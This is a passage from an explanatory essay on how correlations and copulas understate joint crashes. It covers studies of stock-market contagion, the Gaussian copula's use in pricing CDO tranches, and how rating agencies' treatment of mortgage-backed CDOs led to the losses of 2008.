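The correlation declines for larger rises, roughly as the normal distribution predicts, but increases for larger falls. At 10 percentage points, the correlation for falls is more than three times what the normal distribution predicts.

The other pairs show the same asymmetry. At thresholds that Longin and Solnik chose by simulation, the correlation averaged 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the one with Japan. They rejected the normal distribution for large falls in all four pairs, but not for large rises. The sample of extremes is small, about 20 to 30 months per market, but it comes from more than one crash. British stocks, for example, lost more than 8% in 29 different months.

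Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found a similar pattern within the United States. They sorted American stocks into portfolios and measured each portfolio's correlation with the whole market when both had fallen by more than a set amount. The right comparison is again with a normal distribution. If the ordinary correlation is 0.5, a normal distribution implies a correlation of only 0.18 among outcomes in which both returns are more than one standard deviation below average. In falling markets, the measured correlations were on average 11.6 percentage points higher than the normal distribution implied, which would raise 0.18 to about 0.30. In rising markets, Ang and Chen could not distinguish the data from the normal prediction.

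The asymmetry was larger for low-beta stocks, which generally respond little to the market. It was also significant in petroleum and utilities, which investors traditionally hold for safety in a downturn. Correlations therefore understated the risk in a falling market more for the stocks that seemed safest than for other stocks.

Ang and Chen also give an example of a bad state in which dependence is stronger. Two assets alternate between a high-correlation state and a low-correlation state, which are equally common and have the same average returns and volatilities. The overall correlation is 0.5, so an investor who assumes a normal distribution with that correlation gets every average right but still holds too much stock in the high-correlation state. If the correlation in joint falls is 0.10 higher than the normal distribution implies, this investor would need more than 1.2 cents per dollar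 of wealth to make up for the mistake. Models that switch between states like this also came closest to reproducing the actual data, although none reproduced all of the asymmetry.

Correlations can miss joint crashes if these are offset by times when one asset crashes and the other soars. In *Asset Market Linkages in Crisis Periods* (2001, published in a journal in 2004), Hartmann, Straetmans and de Vries avoided correlations and directly estimated how often extremes occurred together for stocks and government bonds in five large economies. Two stock markets were about twice as likely to crash together as two bond markets. Stocks and bonds crashed together about as often as stocks crashed and investors fled into bonds, driving bond prices up. So even when the correlation between stocks and bonds is near zero, bonds may either soften the loss in a stock crash or add to it.

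Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003), in *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, tested the Gaussian copula against the t copula using daily data on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from the end of 2000 to November 2002. They converted each company's returns to percentiles and estimated the correlations from Kendall's rank correlation. The t copula fitted best with 13 degrees of freedom for share prices and 12 for the value of the companies' assets, which they inferred from share prices with a standard model. They could reject values outside the range from 10 to 16 with 99% confidence, and the Gaussian copula with near certainty.

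A t copula with twelve degrees of freedom is a fairly mild departure from the Gaussian copula. At a correlation of 0.5, its tail dependence coefficient is about 0.06. That may hardly matter for one pair of companies, but a bank that holds debts from dozens of companies is exposed to every combination of them.

### The volatility objection

Many earlier studies compared the correlation between markets before and after a crash, found that it had risen, and concluded that the crash had spread by contagion. Forbes and Rigobon cite one study in which the average correlation among twelve stock markets rose from 0.23 before the American crash of October 1987 to 0.39 afterwards. They object that the correlation would have risen even if the link between the markets had not changed, because prices moved more after the crash.

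Suppose the return y in one market depends on the return x in another as

y = a + bx + e,

where e stands for local news that is unrelated to x and always equally variable. In a quiet month, x barely moves and local news accounts for most of the movement in y, so the correlation is low. In a crash, x swings widely and most of the movement in y comes from x. The correlation goes up although b is the same throughout. Longin and Solnik illustrate this with two normally distributed returns whose true correlation is always 0.50. If one sorts the observations by the size of the first market's return, up or down, the correlation is 0.21 in the smaller half and 0.62 in the larger half.

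Forbes and Rigobon correct the measured correlation r as follows:

corrected correlation = r / √(1 + δ(1 − r²)),

where δ is the proportional increase in the variance of x. If the variance is the same as usual, δ is zero and the correction does nothing.

Hong Kong's stock market crashed in October 1997. In their figures, its correlation with the Dutch market was 0.742 in the month from 17 October, compared with 0.347 over the whole period from January 1996. Their results imply that the variance of Hong Kong's returns in that month was about 6.5 times its level for the whole period, so δ is about 5.5. Then 1 − 0.742² is 0.449, the expression under the root is 1 + 5.5 × 0.449 = 3.47, and its square root is 1.86. The corrected correlation is 0.742/1.86, or 0.40, so the correction removes almost all of the increase.

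They applied the same test to three crises and counted the markets whose correlation with the source of the crisis rose significantly:

| Crisis | Markets tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| Mexico, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| United States, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

They concluded that the markets had been closely linked all along, which they call interdependence, and that the crises had not changed the links.

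However, the test is not good at detecting a change. The 1997 turmoil lasted a single month, and although France's corrected correlation with Hong Kong doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, the increase was not statistically significant. Across all 27 markets, the average corrected correlation rose from 0.22 in the stable period to 0.32 in the turmoil. The raw increases were misleading, but the corrected figures are compatible with the links having strengthened moderately.

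The formula also needs assumptions that may fail in a crisis. In the published abstract, Forbes and Rigobon (2002) call the adjustment possible "under certain assumptions". Two of these are that movements in y do not feed back into x and that no unobserved shock affects both. Preliminary results in an earlier version of the paper suggest that violations make little difference. A companion paper, *Contagion in Latin America* (Rigobón and Forbes, 2001), treats feedback and omitted variables as separate sources of bias, and reports that studies which deal with them also find little evidence of stronger links after a crisis. Still, the correction is weakest when an unobserved common factor drives both markets, which is one of the main alternatives to contagion.

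Economists have also never agreed on what "contagion" means. Forbes and Rigobon reserve the word for a link that gets stronger after a shock. If it means instead that one failure raises the chance of another, a constant link can transmit contagion too, provided the fall in Hong Kong caused part of the fall in Amsterdam. Bekaert, Harvey and Ng (2003), in *Market Integration and Contagion*, say contagion is usually defined as correlation beyond what economic fundamentals imply, and note considerable disagreement about what the fundamentals are. Forbes (2012), in *The "Big C"*, later defined contagion by spillovers from extreme negative events and kept "interdependence" for high correlations in all states of the world.

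### Which findings survive

The volatility objection defeats claims of contagion that rest only on a higher correlation after a crash, but not the finding that large falls come together more than a normal distribution predicts. Longin and Solnik compared their estimates with the correlation that a normal distribution would produce beyond the same thresholds, so their benchmark already allows for the selection of extreme months. And if large movements alone raised the correlation, large rises should have shown the effect too, but they did not. Higher volatility in falling markets does not seem to explain this asymmetry either. Longin and Solnik cite simulations by Ang and Bekaert in which even a fairly general model of that kind failed to reproduce it, while a model that switched between states succeeded. Ang and Chen built the same sort of benchmark into their statistic, so the objection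 does not defeat their result either.

Hartmann and colleagues estimated how often markets crash together, and their estimate describes that frequency whether or not the links between markets changed. The t copula result of Mashal and colleagues is harder to interpret because their test treats returns on different days as independent, although volatile days tend to follow one another. If all 30 companies become more volatile at the same time, daily returns pooled over two years can fit a t copula even if the Gaussian copula holds on every day with an unchanged correlation. The t copula then still describes the joint extremes over the two years, but its fit is not evidence that the links between the companies got stronger.

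Joint losses can become much more likely even if the link between two markets doesn't change. Suppose two markets normally have a correlation of 0.35, and call a fall severe if it exceeds two of the market's normal standard deviations. If all shocks are normally distributed, both markets have a severe fall about 0.25% of the time. If the variance in the first market rises to 6.5 times its normal level, as in the Hong Kong example, while b and the variance of the local news stay the same, the probability of two severe falls rises to 4.7%, about 19 times as high. An analyst who had estimated b perfectly from calm data would miss this increase unless they also allowed for larger shocks.

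The market evidence therefore fits a rare bad state, with larger shocks or stronger dependence, rather better than a sudden change in how one market affects another. Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, add some support by finding that lasting spells of high stock market volatility always coincide with economic slowdowns. But the evidence doesn't rule out contagion through links that already existed. It also provides little information about shared defences, because none of these studies measured how much cash investors had left to meet losses when markets began to fall.

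## How the Gaussian copula was used to price pools of loans

From the late 1990s, banks sold more and more securities whose value depended on how many borrowers in a pool would default together. To price them, a bank had to calculate the probability of a large joint loss from the default risk of each borrower. Nearly all banks came to use the Gaussian copula for this.

### Tranches and the order of payment

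A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of debts, such as corporate bonds or loans. A bank sets up a separate legal entity, which uses investors' money to buy the pool and passes the borrowers' payments on to the investors. Investors choose among tranches, or slices of the claims on the pool. The senior tranche is paid first, the mezzanine tranche next and the equity tranche last, so losses reach the equity tranche first and the senior tranche last.

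Donnelly and Embrechts give typical tranche sizes of 5% of the pool for equity, 15% for mezzanine and 80% for senior. If a $100 million pool loses $12 million, the equity investors lose their whole $5 million, the mezzanine investors lose $7 million of their $15 million, and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than 20%, so it can get the top credit rating, AAA, even if the pool as a whole would only rate BBB. The lower tranches pay a higher spread, which is the interest above a benchmark rate.

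The relationship between defaults does not affect the expected loss on the whole pool, but it does affect how that loss is divided between the tranches. If exactly 5% of the loans always defaulted and nothing was recovered, the equity tranche would lose everything and the senior tranche would lose nothing. If instead there were a 5% chance that every loan defaulted and a 95% chance that none did, equity and senior investors would both face a 5% chance of losing everything.

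### Li's method

David Li, who had trained as an actuary, set out his method in *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000), which treats a company's default like a person's death. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a history of the model, traces his idea to the pricing of annuities for married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's chance of dying, and the actuaries Frees, Carriere and Valdez had used a copula to allow for this, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

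The first step is to find the distribution of each borrower's time to default, T, which gives the probability F(t) of default by time t. Li derived F(t) from market prices. In one example, a company pays 3 percentage points a year above the benchmark, and lenders would recover half their money in a default, so the extra interest roughly covers a default rate of 6% a year. At that constant rate, the probability of default within five years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Li preferred prices to historical default rates partly because a trading desk's profits depend on current prices and rating agencies react slowly to news. However, a probability derived this way also includes whatever investors charge for bearing risk.

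The second step joins the default times with a copula:

P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, Tₙ ≤ tₙ) = C(F₁(t₁), …, Fₙ(tₙ)).

A computer can then simulate default times from this joint distribution and calculate what each tranche would receive. The price of a tranche is the average of these payments over many simulations, discounted for the time until payment.

Li's method works with any copula. Li wrote that the problem of finding a joint distribution for given marginals has "no unique solution", and his paper describes several copulas. One is a mixture of independence and perfect dependence, whose tail dependence coefficient is the weight on perfect dependence. The method therefore did not require a copula with a coefficient of zero, such as the Gaussian. Donnelly and Embrechts point out that "Li model" should refer to the general method, although people in finance use it for the Gaussian version.

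Li used the Gaussian copula in his numerical examples. In one, five companies each default at a rate of 10% a year, and a contract pays $1 if any of them defaults within two years. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, because stronger dependence makes it less likely that at least one company defaults.

Practitioners settled on the Gaussian copula for fairly ordinary reasons. Li showed that CreditMetrics, a credit risk measurement system J.P. Morgan had released in 1997, already used it implicitly. According to MacKenzie and Spears, it was also simple and familiar, and commercial software could already generate correlated normal numbers. Donnelly and Embrechts report that the three main rating agencies had all adopted it by the end of 2004.

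### The one-factor model

With 125 companies there are 7,750 pairwise correlations, far more than anyone could estimate well. Most banks cut these to a single number by assuming that companies are correlated only because they all depend on one common factor, which can be thought of as the state of the economy. The value of company i's assets, measured in standard deviations from its average, is

Aᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ,

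where M is the common factor and eᵢ is the company's own factor. All of these factors are independent standard normal variables. The weights make the variance of Aᵢ equal to ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two companies have correlation ρ because they share only the term √ρ × M.

A company defaults if its assets fall below a threshold. If the probability of default over the period is p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5%.

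Now hold the common factor fixed at some value M. The company defaults if its own factor eᵢ is below (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M)/√(1 − ρ), so its default probability becomes

p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M)/√(1 − ρ)).

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, p(M) is 4.1% in an average economy (M = 0) and 14% in a bad one (M = −2). Once M is fixed, nothing else connects the companies, so their defaults are independent. In a very large pool, the fraction that defaults is then almost exactly p(M), by the law of large numbers, and all the remaining uncertainty is about M.

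More than a fraction x of the loans therefore defaults if p(M) is greater than x. Rearranging, this happens when M is below (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ. Because M is standard normal,

P(more than x default) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ).

If nothing is recovered from defaulted loans, a typical senior tranche starts to lose money at x = 20%. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842, so the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.798)/0.316 = −2.68, and the probability is about 0.37%. If the loans were independent, the probability would be practically zero.

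Oldrich Vasicek derived this formula for a firm that wanted banks to diversify by swapping loans with one another, but the banks weren't interested. He recorded it in a confidential note, *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991), and Li remembered seeing a photocopy of the derivation. Vasicek later published the formula in the magazine *Risk*, in *Loan portfolio value* (Vasicek, 2002).

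The result depends heavily on the inputs. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the probability from 0.37% to 4.3%. Doubling the default probability to 10%, with ρ still at 0.1, increases the result to 6.3%. *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, explains that the standard model treats the default probability as fixed and known. If a bank is unsure about it, the risk to the senior tranche may be much larger than the formula suggests, even if the correlation is right.

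The choice of copula also affects the probability. Mashal and colleagues fitted a t copula to company asset values and estimated 12 degrees of freedom. With that copula and the original inputs, the probability is 2.1%, nearly six times the Gaussian figure. But raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.19 in the Gaussian copula also gives 2.1%.

A single common factor also saved computing time. Banks had to recalculate their hedges often, sometimes daily, and MacKenzie and Spears heard of one bank where the simulation took over forty hours. Because defaults are independent once M is fixed, a bank could skip most of the simulation and average over the possible values of M.

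### How correlation affects each tranche

Donnelly and Embrechts illustrate the effect of correlation with a pool of 125 bonds over one year, assuming that nothing is recovered after a default. The equity tranche bears the first three defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next three, and the senior tranche the three after that. They plot each tranche's expected loss against the correlation between default events, for default probabilities from 1% to 4%. Their printed sums omit the cases in which defaults continue after a tranche has lost everything. The table includes those cases and gives the expected number of defaults that each tranche bears, with a last column for defaults beyond the ninth. It uses the correlation ρ of the one-factor model instead of the correlation between default events.

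| Default probability | ρ | Equity (1–3) | Mezzanine (4–6) | Senior (7–9) | Beyond (10–125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.16 |
| 4% | 0 | 2.84 | 1.69 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.64 |

Correlation changes how the expected losses are divided among the tranches but not their total, so each row adds up, apart from rounding, to the expected number of defaults in the whole pool, which is 1.25 or 5.

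The equity tranche always gains from higher correlation. It cannot lose more than three bonds in any year, so it does better when defaults are concentrated in a few terrible years and the other years have hardly any. The top tranche always loses from higher correlation, because losses reach it only in the terrible years.

Higher correlation can raise or lower the mezzanine tranche's expected loss, depending on the default probability. At a default probability of 1%, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 increases the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.23, because the tranche loses money only when four or more loans default, which is rare without correlation. At 4%, the same change cuts the expected loss from 1.69 to 1.00. The pool then averages five defaults, enough to reach the tranche, and correlation produces more years with too few defaults to reach it. Donnelly and Embrechts find the same reversal between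 1% and 4%. In their plots, the senior tranche's expected loss rises with correlation, as it does here between 0 and 0.3. It falls again at extremely high correlation, because this "senior" tranche also has an upper limit and most of the loss is beyond it.

An investor who misjudges the correlation may therefore get even the direction of the mezzanine tranche's response wrong.

### Implied correlation

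In 2003 and 2004, J.P. Morgan and other banks set up markets in standardized CDO tranches, each based on a fixed list of companies (125 in the main North American index). These CDOs were synthetic, meaning they consisted of contracts and nobody had to buy the companies' debts. The seller of "protection" on a tranche covered the tranche's losses in exchange for regular payments from the buyer.

Because the tranches now had public prices, traders could use the model to infer ρ from them. They took the companies' default probabilities from market prices and searched for the value of ρ that made the Gaussian copula reproduce a tranche's price. This value is the tranche's implied correlation.

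The tranches of one CDO never all had the same implied correlation, although they should have, because ρ describes the companies in the pool they share. MacKenzie and Spears found that the top tranche always had a higher implied correlation than the mezzanine tranches, a pattern traders called the correlation skew.

One possible reason for the skew is that investors considered a widespread collapse more likely than a Gaussian copula with a single correlation implied. The market price of the top tranche would then have reflected some of the extreme dependence that the copula lacked, and traders would have needed a higher correlation to match it. A modeller whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed gave a more mundane explanation. The correlation that fitted the lower tranches might imply a spread of only 0.03 percentage points on the top one, and investors would not bother with the legal and accounting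 work for less than about 0.10. The skew is therefore weak evidence about what investors believed.

Implied correlation was sometimes not well defined. At a default probability of 1%, the mezzanine tranche in the table has an expected loss of 0.05 at zero correlation, 0.23 at 0.3 and 0.03 at 1. A price that implied an expected loss of 0.10 would therefore fit two correlations, and no correlation would fit a price that implied a loss of 1. *Credit models and the crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) documents both problems for the main European and American indices.

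A team at J.P. Morgan proposed a method called base correlation to avoid the problem of one tranche price fitting two correlations. For a tranche that covers losses from 3% to 6% of the pool, the method inferred the price of a larger tranche covering losses from 0 to 6%, then found the correlation that fit that price. A tranche that starts at zero always gains from higher correlation, so its price can fit at most one value. By 2005 most investment banks used base correlation, and in normal conditions it let them match every market price exactly, although they still needed a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool.

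### The losses of May 2005

By 2005, many hedge funds had sold protection on equity tranches and bought protection on mezzanine tranches of the same index. They received more for the protection they sold than they paid for the protection they bought. They used the Gaussian copula to choose the relative sizes of the two positions so that, if the spreads of all the companies in the index rose or fell together, the gain on one position would offset the loss on the other.

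The hedge did not cover a change in correlation. Suppose ρ falls from 0.3 to 0 in the pool with a 1% default probability. The equity tranche's expected loss rises from 0.76 to 1.20, which hurts a fund that has promised to cover it. The mezzanine tranche's expected loss falls from 0.23 to 0.05, so the protection the fund has bought on that tranche also loses value.

On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. Donnelly and Embrechts explain that this surprised the market because the investor Kirk Kerkorian had put $870 million into General Motors the day before. Trouble at one or two companies threatens the equity tranche but barely affects the mezzanine, so it has much the same effect on prices as a fall in correlation.

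*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a companion to their history, gives the fullest account of what followed. Their interviewees said that one large hedge fund apparently decided to close its position, which meant buying protection on equity tranches and selling it on mezzanine ones. This raised the price of equity protection and lowered the price of mezzanine protection, so other funds with the same position lost money and began to close theirs too. Several hedge funds and some banks made large losses. The correlation skew became so steep that on some days no correlations in the standard models matched the prices.

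It is unclear how far traders had trusted the model. A banker told the *Financial Times* that month that people had considered the models almost infallible. An interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that no trader was stupid enough to simply trust it, since everybody knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. That could be hindsight, but MacKenzie and Spears find it plausible because traders were already buying and selling correlation, which would make no sense if they expected it to stay constant.

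The episode caused no spectacular bankruptcy and had little effect on how banks modelled CDOs. The models failed again, and for longer, after 2007. This time the cost of protection on the safest tranches rose so high that even the highest correlation could not reproduce it. *Credit models and the crisis* reports that during 2008 base correlation often could not fit the tranches of one of the main American indices. Modellers had assumed that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default. They kept the Gaussian copula but now let recoveries fall when the common factor was bad, which usually restored the fit.

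### Why modellers kept a model they criticised

MacKenzie and Spears based their two articles on documents and 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants" (financial modellers). Eight of the quant interviews took place before the 2007 crisis, and in five of those the quants gave their opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to the model. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, praised its flexibility and speed but acknowledged that it underestimated extreme events.

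The interviewees' most common complaint was the skew. Several also objected that the model's prices did not follow from a hedging strategy. In the standard theory of options, a trader can copy an option's payoff by continually trading the underlying shares, so the cost of doing that fixes the option's price. No such argument justifies the Gaussian copula's prices. One interviewee said it was not a model at all, but an elaborate interpolation between market prices.

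Until about 2005, quants could reasonably say that they had nothing better than the Gaussian copula. Alternatives appeared after that, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched, a fairly small participant in the CDO market. They attribute this mainly to how banks paid traders and checked their work.

A typical trade lasted five to ten years, and most traders expected to leave the bank before it ended. They wanted the bank to record the whole expected profit on the first day, because that year's bonus depended on it. Auditors had become wary of this practice after the energy company Enron, which had used it freely, collapsed in 2001. They accepted a first-day profit only if the inputs to the calculation were observable and the trade looked properly hedged. In practice, they treated implied correlations from the index markets as observable if the standard model had been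 used to calculate them. The bank's risk controllers generally used the same model to decide whether a trade was hedged. One quant described the model's main role as "a device for being able to book P&L", or profit and loss.

A quant with a better model could not easily make money from it. Other banks would keep pricing with the Gaussian copula, so hedges based on the better model might lose money for years and would look wrong to risk controllers in the meantime. Many banks also took part in Totem, a monthly survey in which their trading desks priced the same hypothetical CDOs and saw how close their prices were to the average. A desk could most easily get close to the average by using the same model as everyone else.

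Traders at different firms also negotiated deals in terms of implied correlation. This worked less well than they had hoped, because two banks could put the same correlation into their own versions of the model and get slightly different prices. In 2004, J.P. Morgan tried to persuade the market to quote prices with Vasicek's large-pool formula, which would have removed these differences. Rival banks portrayed the formula as inaccurate, and the attempt failed.

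The model's use was self-reinforcing. Traders needed to predict tomorrow's price, and the best guide to that was the model everyone else used, whether or not it described defaults correctly. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants invented base correlation, adopted it only about a year later, once its competitors were using it.

Five interviews are limited evidence of what quants thought before the crisis, and MacKenzie and Spears acknowledge that the losses of May 2005 may already have influenced the interviewees' opinions. But the later history fits MacKenzie and Spears's explanation. In his lecture slides *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling* (Li, 2017), Li himself listed the Gaussian copula's faults, including incomplete theoretical justification, trouble fitting market prices and poor hedging. He still gave the Gaussian copula with base correlation as current market practice.

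## What went wrong with mortgage securities before 2008

*The formula that killed Wall Street*, Felix Salmon's (2009) cover story for *Wired*, made the Gaussian copula famous outside finance. Salmon argued that Li's formula had been instrumental in the losses that nearly destroyed the banking system. The mortgage securities that lost most did depend on a Gaussian copula model, but it came to be used for them by a different route from the one he describes, and its lack of tail dependence was not the main problem.

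### Salmon's charge

In Salmon's account, the formula reduced the dependence between loans to a single number, which let banks turn almost any pool of debt into AAA securities. The number came from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a particular borrower defaults. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared, so the correlations looked very low. When house prices fell across the country, correlations jumped and the securities failed.

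The article is more nuanced than its title. Salmon lists people who had warned about the model, and he quotes Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, as saying that Li could not be blamed and that bankers had misinterpreted the model. Salmon is also right that the data came from unusually good years.

But the part about credit default swaps does not fit mortgage securities. The main trade body standardised these contracts for asset-backed securities (ABSs), which are claims on pools of loans such as mortgages, only in 2005. A market in tranches of a mortgage index, from which traders could infer a correlation, opened only in February 2007. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews, found that rating agencies took their correlations from other sources. Li's own method used market prices to obtain each borrower's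 default probability, not the correlation.

The agencies' systems mostly resembled the older CreditMetrics rather than Li's version of the model. CreditMetrics models whether a borrower defaults within a fixed period, but not when. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the agencies' partial move to Li's version mattered far less than three other practices: analysing mortgage securities and CDOs separately, estimating default probabilities from benign years, and treating a CDO made of mortgage securities almost like one made of corporate debt.

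### Where the losses fell

An ABS CDO is a CDO whose pool consists of tranches of ABSs, before 2008 mostly mortgage securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, compiled the write-downs that financial firms had announced by January 2009. These four firms lost the most on ABS CDOs:

| Firm | Write-downs on ABS CDOs | Share of the firm's total write-downs |
|---|---|---|
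| Citigroup | $34.1 billion | 62% |
| AIG | $33.2 billion | 50% |
| Merrill Lynch | $26.1 billion | 47% |
| UBS | $21.9 billion | 58% |

Across all the firms in the data, ABS CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion total, mortgage securities held directly for $85 billion, and corporate credit of every kind for $53 billion.

These figures count against the idea that Li's model brought down the banks through the trading desks that used it every day, which dealt in CDOs of corporate debt. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that a desk losing a billion dollars would be very notable in normal times, but that it would take a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion to bring down a global bank. Even losses on ABS CDOs do not explain every failure, since Lehman Brothers, the most famous bankruptcy of the crisis, wrote down only $0.2 billion on them.

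Banks were supposed to sell such risks to other investors, but few outsiders wanted the safest slice of an ABS CDO, the "super-senior" part of its AAA debt, which typically paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate. According to MacKenzie, banks that made ABS CDOs on a large scale had little choice but to keep most of these slices or pay insurers such as AIG to cover them. The losses therefore fell on the firms the rest of the financial system depended on.

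### Two ratings, one after the other

The three main rating agencies each had one group that rated ABSs and another that rated CDOs, and they kept this division when ABS CDOs appeared. The ABS group rated each mortgage security using statistical models of borrowers and stress scenarios drawn from history, without explicitly modeling correlation. The CDO group took those ratings as given and ran the securities through its Gaussian copula system as if they were corporate bonds.

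The CDO group needed a default probability, a recovery rate and a correlation. The correlation was the hardest to estimate because mortgage securities had no share prices to compare and had hardly ever defaulted. Standard & Poor's tried to estimate the correlation statistically, but one of MacKenzie's interviewees said the data were too limited to give reliable results.

In November 2001 the agency released its system, CDO Evaluator, which used a correlation of 0.3 between ABSs of the same sector, such as subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). This was the number it used for companies in the same industry, chosen partly to reproduce the ratings of an earlier method that had no explicit correlation. Moody's started from 0.22 for subprime mortgage securities and usually added 0.1 for two issued in the same year. Fitch used about 0.55, but its system worked in annual steps,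 which weakened the effect of a given correlation. By 2006 Fitch rated only about 15% of CDOs.

The choice of 0.3 did not look reckless in 2001. Subprime mortgage securities made up only 30% to 40% of the pools at the time, so the correlation between sectors mattered at least as much. For that, Standard & Poor's used 0.1, compared with zero for companies in different industries. Later data did not make 0.3 look too low either. MacKenzie cites an estimate published in 2004 that put the average correlation between losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 at just 0.06. But house prices did not fall nationally in those years, so the common factor that mattered most had barely moved.

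By 2004, subprime mortgage securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of a pool. Annual issuance of ABS CDOs grew from just over $20 billion in 2001 to $308 billion in 2006. The correlation within a sector now largely determined the rating, and it was still about 0.3.

### Why diversified tranches fail together

Suppose a pool contains 5,000 mortgages, each with a 5% probability of default. They follow the one-factor Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.1, and lenders recover nothing after a default. A mezzanine tranche bears the losses between 15% and 18% of the pool.

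In a pool this large, borrowers' individual misfortunes move the default rate by only about half a percentage point once the common factor M is fixed, so the tranche's losses depend almost entirely on M. Under the large-pool formula, the tranche starts to lose money when M falls below −2.09, which has a probability of 1.8%, and its investors lose everything if M falls to −2.46.

If a second pool of the same kind depends on the same M, the mezzanine tranches of the two pools always fail together. The correlation between the tranches is therefore 1, even though the correlation between any two loans is 0.1.

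Real pools also have influences of their own, such as a careless lender or a local recession. To allow for these, give each pool j its own factor

Mⱼ = √β × G + √(1 − β) × Rⱼ,

where G is a national factor and Rⱼ affects only that pool, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Two loans in the same pool still have correlation ρ. Two loans in different pools have correlation ρβ, because they share only G.

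A tranche fails when its Mⱼ falls below −2.09, just as a company defaults when its asset value falls below a threshold. The right correlation for the CDO model is therefore the correlation between two pools' factors, which is β. Since β = ρβ/ρ,

correlation between tranches = correlation between loans in different pools / correlation between loans in the same pool.

The correlation between tranches depends only on the ratio of the loan correlation across pools to the loan correlation within them. If loans have a correlation of 0.08 across pools and 0.10 within them, the tranches have a correlation of 0.8. A default on one loan then raises the probability of default on a loan in another pool from 5% to about 7%, which an analyst could easily miss. But the failure of one mezzanine tranche raises the probability that another fails from 1.8% to 42%. If the correlation between tranches were 0.3,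 that probability would rise to only 8%.

This result assumes a Gaussian copula throughout, with a tail dependence coefficient of zero for any β below 1. It doesn't require a t copula or any change in correlation during a crisis.

The ratio was probably high in practice. The rating agencies penalised geographic concentration, so the firms that assembled mortgage securities spread each pool across the country as widely as they could, and two pools often had much the same geography. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that, on average, about 70% of the securities in an ABS CDO were residential mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19% were CDO tranches backed by housing. In about three-quarters of ABS CDOs, the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

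In around 2006, some specialists at one rating agency calculated the correlation between BBB tranches of mortgage securities. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages, chose the loan correlation to match the tranches' typical ratings, and simulated which BBB tranches would default. They told MacKenzie that the result was about 0.8. But they were not responsible for rating ABS CDOs, knew that the method was simplistic, and never wrote it up.

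The two-step method wrongly counted the benefit of diversification twice. A corporate bond carries a lot of risk specific to one company, such as a fraud or a failed product, and pooling many bonds dilutes it. A mortgage security already pools many loans, so most of its remaining risk comes from national conditions, which a second round of pooling cannot remove.

### What the error did to AAA ratings

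Hardie and MacKenzie show typical proportions for a CDO built from mezzanine mortgage tranches in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (2014). The super-senior slice was 62% of the total, so it lost money only if the pool lost more than 38%. If each mezzanine tranche fails with probability 1.8% and then loses everything, the large-pool formula gives the probability of a super-senior loss:

| Correlation between mezzanine tranches | Probability of a super-senior loss |
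|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.40% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.8% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the "safest" part of the CDO is nearly as likely to suffer a loss as the BBB-type securities inside it. A loss to that part is ten times as likely at a correlation of 0.5 as at 0.3. This agrees with one of MacKenzie's interviewees, who said a correlation of 0.5 would have made such CDOs unprofitable to produce, because too little of each one could have been rated AAA.

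The mistake could cause large losses even for traders who were pessimistic about mortgages. A Morgan Stanley trading group had bet $2 billion against mezzanine mortgage tranches. Between September 2006 and January 2007 it also took on the risk of super-senior ABS CDO tranches, and it lost $9 billion. Holding both positions makes most sense if the traders expected many mezzanine tranches to fail, but not nearly all of them at once.

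### Default probabilities, correlations and copulas

Errors in the default probabilities, the correlations and the copula can all make a senior tranche look too safe. The next table starts from the same two-stage example and changes one assumption at a time. The t copulas have 12 degrees of freedom, the number Mashal and colleagues estimated for company asset values. The results show roughly how sensitive each stage is to these assumptions, but they are not estimates for actual mortgages.

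| Assumption changed | More than 20% of loans default | Mezzanine tranche fails | Super-senior tranche of the CDO loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37% | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| Loan correlation 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 4.3% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
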